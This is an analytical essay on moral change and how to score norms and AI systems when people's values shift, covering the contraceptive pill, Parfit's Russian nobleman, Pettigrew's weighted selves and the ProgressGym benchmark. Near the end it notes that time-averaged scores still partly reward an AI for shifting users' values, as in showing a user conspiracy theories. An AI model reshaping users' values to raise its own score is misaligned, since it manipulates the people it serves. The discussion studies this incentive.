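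Surveys should also ask how sure people are and what would change their minds, because in Qiu and colleagues' account, confidence hardens beliefs even when their content stays the same. People's conversations with AI may give an earlier warning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses a checklist for "value judgment distortion". One sign is an AI that gives confident moral verdicts instead of helping users clarify their own values. This doesn't prove that anybody's values have changed, but researchers can look for it without a comparison group.

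Comparison groups will become harder to find as more people use assistants. People without assistants live among people who have them, and in the model neighbours draw each other's values together. If institutions respond to public opinion, a strong pull on most of the population also slows change for everyone else. The two groups would look similar because both had slowed down, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the assistants had no effect. Trials will therefore be most informative if they begin while many people still don't use an assistant.

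## The contraceptive pill: telling moral learning from other value change

In the model of users and assistants, the researchers decided which values were best, so they could tell whether people were improving. Nobody can do that for a real society. Moral learning is value change that counts as an improvement because it responds to reasons or experience, so showing that people now think differently is not enough to identify it. For example, sexual morality clearly changed after the contraceptive pill arrived, but people disagree about how much the pill contributed and whether the change was good.

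### What the pill did in the Netherlands

Van de Poel starts from the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra's claim that the contraceptive pill was "a motor of moral change". Swierstra bases this on the Netherlands, where a conservative sexual morality was dominant before the pill and changed radically in the decades after it. He adds that many Dutch people kept the traditional morality and that others might have abandoned it even without the pill.

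Van de Poel finds further reasons for doubt in an article by Ketting in a Dutch medical journal. When the pill arrived, around 1963, many people's personal values had already begun to shift, although public morality had not. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, so the possibility of casual sex can't explain the change by itself. Van de Poel thinks it mattered more that women could take the pill without planning to have sex, for instance for medical reasons, which made the pill less taboo. By 1976, 40 percent of Dutch women used it, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality.

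On this account, the pill helped make public a change that was already under way. Van de Poel describes how a public morality can persist after people have privately stopped believing in it. In what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, everyone follows a norm they privately dislike because each person believes the others approve of it. If this was partly true of the Netherlands in 1963, a survey of people's own beliefs would have given a different score for the same norm than a survey of what they thought others expected. The second score could then have fallen steeply without anyone changing their own view of the norm.

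### Explaining a change and judging it

Van de Poel separates descriptive accounts, which explain why values changed, from normative accounts, which judge the change or ask whether moral values themselves can change. Someone can accept his whole explanation of the Dutch case and still call the result moral progress, moral regress or morally neutral, or be uncertain. Van de Poel gives no verdict himself, but he allows that if people had good reasons for changing their values, those reasons may affect our judgement.

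The family doctors had a fairly good reason to prescribe the pill. They had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they didn't want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern now gave them a reason to prescribe it. But the abortion rate hardly changed. Ketting's explanation is that the pill led people to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they became less willing to accept an accidental one. The doctors had reasoned well from the facts they had, but their forecast assumed that everyone else's values would stay the same.

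Van de Poel doesn't think the pill changed what is morally acceptable, as opposed to what people accept, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. This seems too quick. If part of the case against sex outside marriage was the risk of having a child nobody could support, reliable contraception weakened that part. The same concern for children would then lead to a different judgement, and the earlier judgement might have been right at the time. A change in what people accept can therefore be correct even if their earlier view wasn't a mistake.

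### What would count as learning

The American philosopher John Dewey treated general values as hypotheses that people carry over from earlier experience and test in new situations. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) builds on his idea of inquiry. Inquiry begins when something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what. People use their existing values to identify the problem, try a solution and see whether it works. If it doesn't, they try again and may end up revising a value.

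In van de Poel and Kudina's example, Jane has four slices of bread to share with her brother and decides that it is fair to take three because she is hungrier. If this reading of fairness applies only to one lunch, they call it value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions in other situations, and society comes to understand justice as distribution by need, they call it value adaptation. In value emergence, no existing value helps and a new one forms. Their example is sustainability, which German foresters coined as a term in 1713 and which became a global concern in the late twentieth century.

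On this view, there is evidence of learning if the revised value works better in a situation where the old one worked badly, and preferably in several. Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses of 2013, is a small example. Google treated privacy as the wearer's control over their data, which missed the unease of people nearby who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming them.

The difficulty is that people use the revised value to decide whether the problem has gone. Van de Poel and Kudina accept this, and say that people judge the situation and the values together. If the purchase explanation is right, the Haifa fine also ended an unease, since parents no longer felt guilty about coming late, but the teachers still had to wait. Van de Poel and Kudina reply that whether a solution works depends largely on the external world, and that Jane would do better to involve her brother than to decide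 for him. The evidence of learning is much better if the people burdened by the new arrangement also find that it solves the problem.

In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the test of learning is how well a person's beliefs fit together. People revise their judgements about particular cases or their general principles until the two agree. Van de Poel and Kudina come close to this when they say that values justify a choice by connecting it to earlier judgements and to those of other people. Suppose a doctor believes that adults should decide about their own bodies but refuses the pill to unmarried women. If she notices the conflict and stops refusing, she can say what changed and why, which is evidence of learning.

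She could have removed the conflict just as well by concluding that adults shouldn't make decisions about their own bodies. Either set of beliefs would seem coherent to her afterwards, as a conspiracy theory often does to its believers. Coherence is therefore weak evidence of moral learning, and we need to know which belief she gave up and what persuaded her.

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, look at the period between old and new values, when people don't know which values apply. They imagine people praising chastity one year and, once the pill is available, celebrating reproductive autonomy the next, with no more trouble than adjusting to life in another country. Real changes are often much more disruptive, and Nickel and colleagues attribute this to moral uncertainty, which individuals feel and groups work through in public argument. They look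 for traces of it in interviews, oral histories, newspapers and professional debates.

Such traces can show that people weighed reasons. The imaginary society and one that argued for ten years may end up with the same values, but only the second leaves evidence of having thought about them. Still, the theory explains why a change is disruptive, not whether it is an improvement, since people can also resolve their uncertainty by adopting something worse. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) compares the view that moral uncertainty is always harmful, because it prevents people from knowing their obligations, with a qualified view that it is harmless if it expresses a deliberative virtue or if the innovation is "for the best" in historical perspective. Under the historical condition, the people who judge the innovation already live with its result.

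Theories of moral progress try to say directly what makes a change an improvement. Van de Poel describes progress as bringing people's values closer to the correct moral values, so evidence of progress would have to include some knowledge of what those are. Realists hold that moral values exist independently of anyone's opinion, but they have trouble explaining how we find out about them. Other philosophers base values on what people desire on reflection, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. These desires are easier to observe, but they can also be bad.

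Agreement doesn't show that a value change was moral learning either. Van de Poel cites a result by the philosopher Graham Oddie about people who care about one another and revise their desires accordingly. Under fairly mild conditions, they come to desire the same things. But if one of them is an egoist, the others may adapt their desires completely to the egoist's.

Van de Poel himself suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, and a value change as justified when new information or experience justifies the change of belief. This comes closest to the idea of moral learning. It can also partly answer the objection that the later view always judges the earlier one, because we can ask whether people with the old values would have accepted the reason for the change if shown the new facts. The Dutch doctors would have accepted it. If the purchase explanation is right, the Haifa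 parents of the first week would probably not have agreed that paying 10 shekels made lateness fair to the teachers.

Passing the test is good evidence of learning, but a change that fails it may still be a case of learning. Many slaveholders would have rejected the case for abolition, which doesn't show that abolition was a mistake. Van de Poel also points out that new technologies create experiences nobody has had before, and someone without the experience may be unable to assess a reason that depends on it. When a change fails the test, one has to look further, starting with the people the old norm harmed.

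### Why the score falls

Suppose a health service lets doctors prescribe the pill only to married women, and the rule's alignment score falls from 0.5 to −0.3 over twenty years. The invented numbers below show four ways this could happen.

| What happened | Old behaviour, old values | New behaviour, old values | Old behaviour, new values | New behaviour, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors began to refuse many married women too | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
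| Better contraception removed the rule's justification | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| People learned that the rule had always been unfair | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| A campaign of false claims turned people against the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A measure with fixed values produces the second column of scores. It would still give the rule 0.5 after people had learned that it was unfair. An office that only asks people for their current values gets −0.3 in every row. All four scores together can separate a change in behaviour or conditions from a change in values, but the rows for learning and for false claims are identical, so no calculation on these scores can distinguish them.

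The office needs to know why people's values changed, because the right response depends on the cause. If people have learned something, the service should change the rule and perhaps compensate the women it turned away. If they believed false claims, it should correct the claims. A sensible report would add one of van de Poel's four verdicts to the values part of the score, with "uncertain" as the default.

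### Changes of mind and noise

Sometimes an apparent value change is noise rather than learning or manipulation. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the researchers repeated six of them twice in every session. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

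When participants answered the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If each answer is an independent draw, two answers from the same person will disagree up to 11 percent of the time at a 6 percent departure rate and up to 32 percent at a 20 percent rate. Researchers who surveyed each person once and again five years later could easily mistake this inconsistency for a change in values.

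Some participants relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or may have worked out what they really cared about, in which case it should follow their later answers. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave the features, and models trained on their answers made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of the most stable participants. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days, so the study provides little evidence about how far values move in a decade.

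### ProgressGym: learning from nine centuries of text

A more ambitious idea is to train AI systems on the history of moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems would lock in the moral blind spots of the present, and proposed "progress alignment", in which a system learns how human morality has improved. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two versions of the language model Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for each of nine centuries. The 18 models stand in for the people of their time, and each is scored with 5,104 questions on 19 dimensions, including attitudes to harm, loyalty and authority.

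The researchers then set three tasks, scored by how similar two models' answers are across the dimensions, and compared two strategies. A following system trains on each century's preferences as they arrive, while an extrapolating system trains on a forecast of later preferences. The table gives the best result for each strategy.

| Task | Aim | Perfect score | Following | Extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
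| Follow | Match the values of the current century | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | Match the values of later centuries | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Co-evolve | Influence simulated people so that their values end up close to those of later centuries | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

The co-evolve task was the only one where extrapolating did slightly better than following, and it did slightly worse in the task designed for prediction. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and they ran these experiments only on the smaller models. They also didn't compare either strategy with a model whose values never changed. Such a model might do well, because the stand-ins for different centuries gave very similar answers on some dimensions.

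The simplest form of extrapolation continues a straight line. If people preferred the chaste answer to a question in one century (−1) and the permissive answer in the next (+1), the forecast is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, and the training data includes the permissive answer three times. The calculation would be the same if the change had been a mistake.

The scoring also treats later values as better, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Later centuries count for more in the predict and co-evolve tasks, and in the predict task a system that held twenty-first-century values from the start would get full marks.

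The historical models are also doubtful evidence of past values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval books, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king is that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the mix of sources varies between centuries, so some of the apparent change in values may reflect a change in the kind of text that survives. Qiu and colleagues add that extrapolation can strengthen an existing trend but has no clear way to produce a new moral concept, such as sustainability.

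*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, focuses on detecting when AI holds back moral progress rather than on predicting that progress. In their simulations, the loss of diversity was visible before opinions locked in, so it could serve as a warning. The 2026 model of users and assistants represents how quickly people adapt but takes the best values as given. Keswani and colleagues study real people instead of simulated centuries, though only for two weeks. None of these later studies repeats ProgressGym's tasks with better historical models or measures moral progress independently of the researchers' own view of it.

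### Designing for values that may change

Engineers can prepare for value change without knowing whether it will be an improvement. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies. An adaptable design lets people change the product itself, as with an app whose settings users can adjust. A design that is flexible in use lets people use the same product differently, like a thermostat they can set by hand when they come to care more about saving energy. A value-robust design is good enough under several sets of values, even if it isn't the best under today's values.

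They suggest listing the sets of values that might matter and choosing the design with the best average score. In the tax society, suppose the designer lists two sets, one based only on equality and the other only on fairness. The product norms have the best average, 0.795, but score only 0.71 on equality. The most compatible norms average 0.74 and never score below that. The difference is small here, but an average can hide a disastrous result under one set of values, so the lowest score is a better guide to whether a design is "good enough".

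None of the three strategies distinguishes moral learning from other value change. An adaptable chatbot would adjust to Bob the conspiracy theorist as readily as to someone with better reasons, and a robust design covers only the values its designers thought of. The strategies still make mistakes much easier to correct, which is a good reason to use them when it isn't yet clear which changes are improvements. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that making a product technically robust may make it less adaptable, so designers may have to choose between the two.

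They also propose monitoring values throughout a product's life. One tool, ValueMonitor, traces values in written sources over time, even where the texts don't name them. It could show that people write more about privacy, but someone would still have to find out why.

Scheduled re-elicitation, in which a designer asks people about their values at regular intervals, is more useful if it also measures noise. Suppose a hospital repeats a survey of two-way choices after five years and 25 percent of the answers differ. If the same people's answers differ 20 percent of the time when they are asked two weeks apart, the share of all answers that reflect a real change is about (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.20), or 8 percent. The hospital should also ask people for their reasons and have them judge some decisions from five years earlier. If they condemn both the old and the new decisions, they may have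 discovered a fault. If they condemn only the new ones, it is more likely that the decisions or the conditions have changed.

Before the hospital changes the weights in its score, the people affected should discuss the change. The discussion should include people who still hold the old view, people disadvantaged by either view and, if possible, some who have left. They can ask what new fact or experience prompted the change, whether supporters of the old view accept it as relevant, and whether the hospital's own system produced the change. Meanwhile, the hospital can publish the score under both the old and new weights.

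If people discover that a rule harms someone, the harm continues while they deliberate. The hospital can suspend such a rule at once and settle the weights later. It should also write down the reasons for any change it adopts, including the forecasts they depend on. If someone had recorded that "doctors should prescribe the pill because it will reduce abortions," a later panel could have checked whether it did.

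## Parfit's Russian nobleman: deciding for a self whose values will change

A hospital can revise its weights after people's values have changed, but some decisions must be made before the change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

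Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit finds it plausible that the husband can't, because his wife made her promise to the young socialist, who in an important sense no longer exists.

The young man's own decision raises a scoring problem. If time 0 is the day he signs and time 1 is the day the land changes hands, giving the land away gets a high A(1|0) and a low A(1|1). Unlike the parents in Haifa, he knows this when he chooses.

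### His values now or his values then

Parfit argues that a person should act on the ideals he holds now, because giving equal weight to future values that he now thinks worthless would mean treating his ideals as mere tastes. To the objection that people learn, Parfit replies that someone who expects to grow wiser, and can predict what he will come to believe, has in effect already changed his mind. The Russian expects to be corrupted, so his prediction gives him no reason to defer to the landowner he will become. Parfit's reply doesn't cover changes that nobody can predict, which probably include most moral learning.

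Parfit admits it may seem arrogant to assume that one's present values are the right ones. But this doubt would be a reason to give weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to those of one's later self.

For other decisions, later values seem the better guide. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays £50 now. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he has little reason to pay.

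Relying only on later values goes wrong when the decision shapes them. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would love a child conceived later just as much, so her later approval doesn't favor either choice. She can decide by her present preference for a child without the risk.

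### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew came to the problem through his own long indecision about adopting a child. He proposes treating a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of all of them. To evaluate an option, the chooser lists the possible futures, including how his values would develop in each, and calculates

value of an option = sum over futures of [probability of the future, given the option × sum over selves of (weight × that self's rating of the future)]

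The weights in each future add up to 1, and the probabilities are the present self's alone. At every age he tries to believe what is true, so his present self can use what he knows about his other selves' beliefs as evidence. His ratings have no such shared aim, and a self whose ratings he ignored would have a complaint.

The table gives invented ratings, from −1 to 1, by three of the Russian's selves. The boy had no ideals yet and mildly liked the idea of owning land.

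| Outcome | Boy | Young socialist | Landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peasants get the land | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| He keeps the land | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

The result depends on the weights:

| Weights for boy, socialist and landowner | Peasants get the land | He keeps the land |
|---|---|---|
| Present values only: 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| Later values only: 0, 0, 1 | −0.60 | 0.90 |
| Equal: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.07 | 0.13 |
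| By years of life (15, 5 and 30): 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Mostly present: 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.13 |

With equal weights, the socialist and the landowner cancel out, because each prefers his own outcome by 1.5. The boy's mild preference then decides, which seems absurd. Weighting each self by how many years it lasts is even worse for the socialist, because he will be a landowner for longer. In general, the peasants get the land only if the socialist's weight exceeds the landowner's by at least 13 percent of the boy's.

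The draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies the same method to AI agents whose desires can change. These agents evaluate each action by their future utility functions as well as their present ones.

### What sets the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, but he offers considerations for choosing them. These build on Parfit's view that how closely a person's selves at two ages are connected matters more than the fact that they are the same person. A self gets more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present one, so distant years usually count for less. It also gets more weight if its values are closer to the present self's, at least on the matter being decided.

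Pettigrew argues that past selves can count too, using a case involving two people. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but her late grandmother, who gave up her own pursuits to educate Roshni, wanted her to go. Most people would accept this as a good reason to go. A past self who made sacrifices for the present one may similarly deserve some weight.

On these considerations, the landowner gets little weight, and the young man should sign. Pettigrew adds that a self with more extreme values also gets less weight, so a future self can't determine the decision just by having very strong preferences. His example is Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now and expects to regret it when he retires. But this works only if the weight falls fast enough as the selves' values move further apart. If quadrupling the distance between two selves' values only halved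 the weight, the retired Fernando's preferences would still prevail if he were selfish enough. Pettigrew doesn't specify the rate.

Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that if the landowner is a different self whom the young man's promises can't bind, the young man also has no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. The wife has changed over those twenty years too, so her promise may have lapsed. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and her husband keeps some of his power to release her from it, and Beck sees no way to tell which is stronger.

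Beck's objection concerns promises, but it also weakens the case for using closeness to set weights. We may care less about a distant later self, but we don't usually think that caring less about someone entitles us to dispose of their property. These sums also leave out the peasants, whose livelihoods depend on the decision.

### Putting selves on one scale

A weighted sum requires ratings that mean the same thing for every self. Rescaling each self's ratings to a common range, from worst outcome to best, makes the result depend on which outcomes are on the list. Pettigrew rejects this rule because someone could raise his rating of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse and worse tortures.

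He also considers using as a fixed point something that a person values equally before and after the change, an idea he adapts from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty. Suppose Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity more. Her taste in ice cream stays the same, but ice cream doesn't work as a fixed point, because she can only have it as part of a whole life, and she rates that life differently now that she is a police officer.

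Pettigrew's solution is to ask people to compare differences between their ratings. Suppose Aneri used to rate life as an officer with vanilla ice cream at 3 and the same life with chocolate at 3.5. If she judges that her rating of the chocolate life has since risen by the same amount as that difference, her new rating is 4 on the old scale. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to put her old and new ratings on one scale. Surveys could ask such questions, though the answers would rely on people's memory of how strongly they once felt.

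Some decisions don't require knowing exactly how the ratings of people with different values compare. The Russian becomes a landowner whether or not he signs, so adding 0.5 to all the landowner's ratings would raise both totals equally and leave their order unchanged. At the Haifa day-care centres, on the purchase explanation, some parents thought that paying made lateness fair only because the fine had been introduced. Adding 0.5 to their ratings would therefore raise only the fine's score. Comparisons are least reliable when the norm itself has changed people's values.

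### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The Russian has a fairly good idea of what the landowner will want. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people often lack this knowledge when it matters most. She uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she can't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know how much she will value it. Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in Mary's position. The experience is transformative in two ways: it teaches them something they could learn only by having it, and it may replace their core preferences. Paul concludes that their choice isn't rational if they make it by imagining what parenthood would be like for them.

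Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that a new experience's resemblance to familiar ones often gives us partial knowledge of it, which is enough to estimate how much we would like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling is some evidence of what being a parent is like.

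Pettigrew treats the unknown rating as another uncertainty. In his example, 30 percent of parents rate parenthood at −12, 60 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10. Someone who uses these shares as probabilities for their own rating gets an expected value of −3.6 + 1.8 + 1.0 = −0.8, which they can compare with their rating of a life without children.

Paul objects that a person who decides this way has handed the choice to statistics about other people and is alienated from it. Pettigrew replies that the statistics are evidence about one's own future ratings, which seems right. Sarah Moss's objection is harder to answer. The statistics may not apply to this person, who may belong to a subgroup with quite different experiences and often can't tell whether they do.

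Both objections apply to new technologies. Participants who talked with an AI about personal matters came to want these conversations more, and nobody could have learned from them beforehand how they would feel. A company could survey earlier users, but the survey would include only people who chose to start.

### Weights that change and selves that a choice creates

The young socialist gives most of the weight to his current self. Thirty years later, the landowner he has become does the same. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the landowner gets a value of −0.12 for giving the land away and 0.35 for keeping it. Both follow Pettigrew's method correctly, yet the landowner tries to undo what the socialist did.

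One of Pettigrew's proofs shows that changing weights can also leave a person worse off by any standard. This example follows his method. On Monday, a person values Saturday's chocolate at 90 percent of Friday's, and on Wednesday at 50 percent. On Monday she can choose one bar on each day, or 0.55 bars on Friday and 1.6 on Saturday. She chooses the second option, because it is worth 0.55 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.99 to her and the first is worth 1.9. On Wednesday she can swap this for 0.95 bars on Friday and 0.9 on Saturday. She accepts, because the new option is now worth 1.40 to her and the old one 1.35. She ends up with less chocolate on both days than if she had chosen one bar a day.

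Fixed weights would prevent this, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, which could alienate people from their own decisions. He concludes that being open to such exploitation doesn't make someone irrational. That may be a good defence of a person, but an office that revises norms has less excuse, because it can check each proposal against every earlier norm, including the ones it has abandoned.

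Giving a person's past, present and future selves equal weight has another fault, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose someone's past and present selves rate life in an oppressive society at 0.1. Through activism she could improve society enough for all her selves to rate it at 0.3. Or she could learn to approve of the oppression, so that her future self rates it at 0.8. With equal weights, learning to approve scores higher, at (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, compared with 0.3 for activism. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Giving less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones fixes the example once the future self's weight falls below about 29 percent. He also considers giving no weight to impermissible values, but that wouldn't stop people from abandoning harmless values just because others are easier to satisfy.

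"Adaptive preferences" is the term philosophers and economists use for preferences that shrink to fit what is available. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen warned that people in long-term deprivation may learn to want very little, so a measure of satisfied desires understates what they lack.

Giving more weight to future selves whose values are close to a person's present values protects people only if their present values haven't already adapted to their circumstances. A woman who grew up without access to school may now care little about education. If schooling would make her value it highly, her educated self gets little weight because its values are far from her present ones. The rule that stops the activist from giving in therefore also counts against this woman going to school.

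Pettigrew's account avoids some mistakes about selves that a choice creates. It compares how each future self would rate the life it actually gets, and ignores whether that self would have preferred another. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate. Either way you will prefer chocolate ice cream to lemon sorbet, but the first pill with sorbet is clearly the better choice, because you will love what you eat instead of hating it.

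The same issue arises with nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but they may approve only because it changed their values. In a later paper, Pettigrew uses his account of changing selves to look for a better test.

### A score averaged over the times of judgement

The same method gives a time-averaged score for a norm or an AI system:

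Ā(s) = sum over t of w(t) × A(s|t)

Here w(t) is the weight of the values held at time t, and the weights add up to 1. A fixed score puts all the weight on time 0, and a score based on asking people again puts it all on time s. If future values are uncertain, we calculate Ā for each way they might develop and average the results, weighting each by its probability.

On the purchase explanation of the Haifa fine, the increased lateness scores −0.85 by the parents' old values and 1 by their new ones. Without the fine, lateness and values would have stayed the same, with a score of 0.20. If the old values get weight w and the new ones get 1 − w, the fine scores 1 − 1.85w, which is higher than 0.20 only if the new values get more than about 57 percent of the weight. In Bob's case, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than doing nothing only if the values he would have as a believer get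 more than 55 percent.

Unlike a fixed score, the average lets people's changes of mind count. But it still partly rewards an AI for changing what its user wants, so training on the average instead of on users' current values would weaken the AI's incentive to manipulate them without removing it. In some cases the weights hardly matter. For the company that monitored its employees' screens, stopping the monitoring scores higher than waiting for employees to get used to it, unless their old values get no weight at all.

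An average can hide disagreement between standards. The country whose incomes became more equal while its people came to care about wealth scored 0.3 by the old standard and −0.4 by the new one. The equally weighted average, −0.05, looks like indifference, though neither score is close to zero. Publishing both scores next to the average avoids this.

The level of detail in which outcomes are described can also change the result. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man considering adopting a girl would, at every age, assign a value of 2 to being her parent and 1 to not adopting. But how much he likes having an introverted or an extroverted child will shift as he learns which she is. If he lists these as separate outcomes and weights his selves equally, the value of adopting falls from 2 to 0, and he should no longer adopt. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover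 everything that any of the selves will ever care about, but a designer can't do that for values that nobody has yet.

The average also fails to separate learning from corruption. If the Russian had begun as a landowner and expected to become a socialist, the same numbers in reverse would favour keeping the land. Someone who thinks he should give it away in both cases must base the weights on the reasons for the change, as in the test for the contraceptive pill, and not on closeness alone.

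Pettigrew compares a person to a university, whose members in 1925 and 2018 are different people, and the present self to its chief executive. For one person, it is at least clear who the chief executive is. In a group, weighting different times also means weighting different people, including former and future members. The owner of a day-care centre could give the new values 60 percent of the weight and report that the fine had succeeded. She should fix the weights before she sees the results, or publish the weight at which the ranking changes and let readers judge.

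A developer training an AI can't leave the weights open in this way, because training requires a number. The developer could ask current users, but they have the same reason to favour themselves as the young socialist had. An elected panel with seats for former users would be fairer, though it would still have to guess what later users would want.
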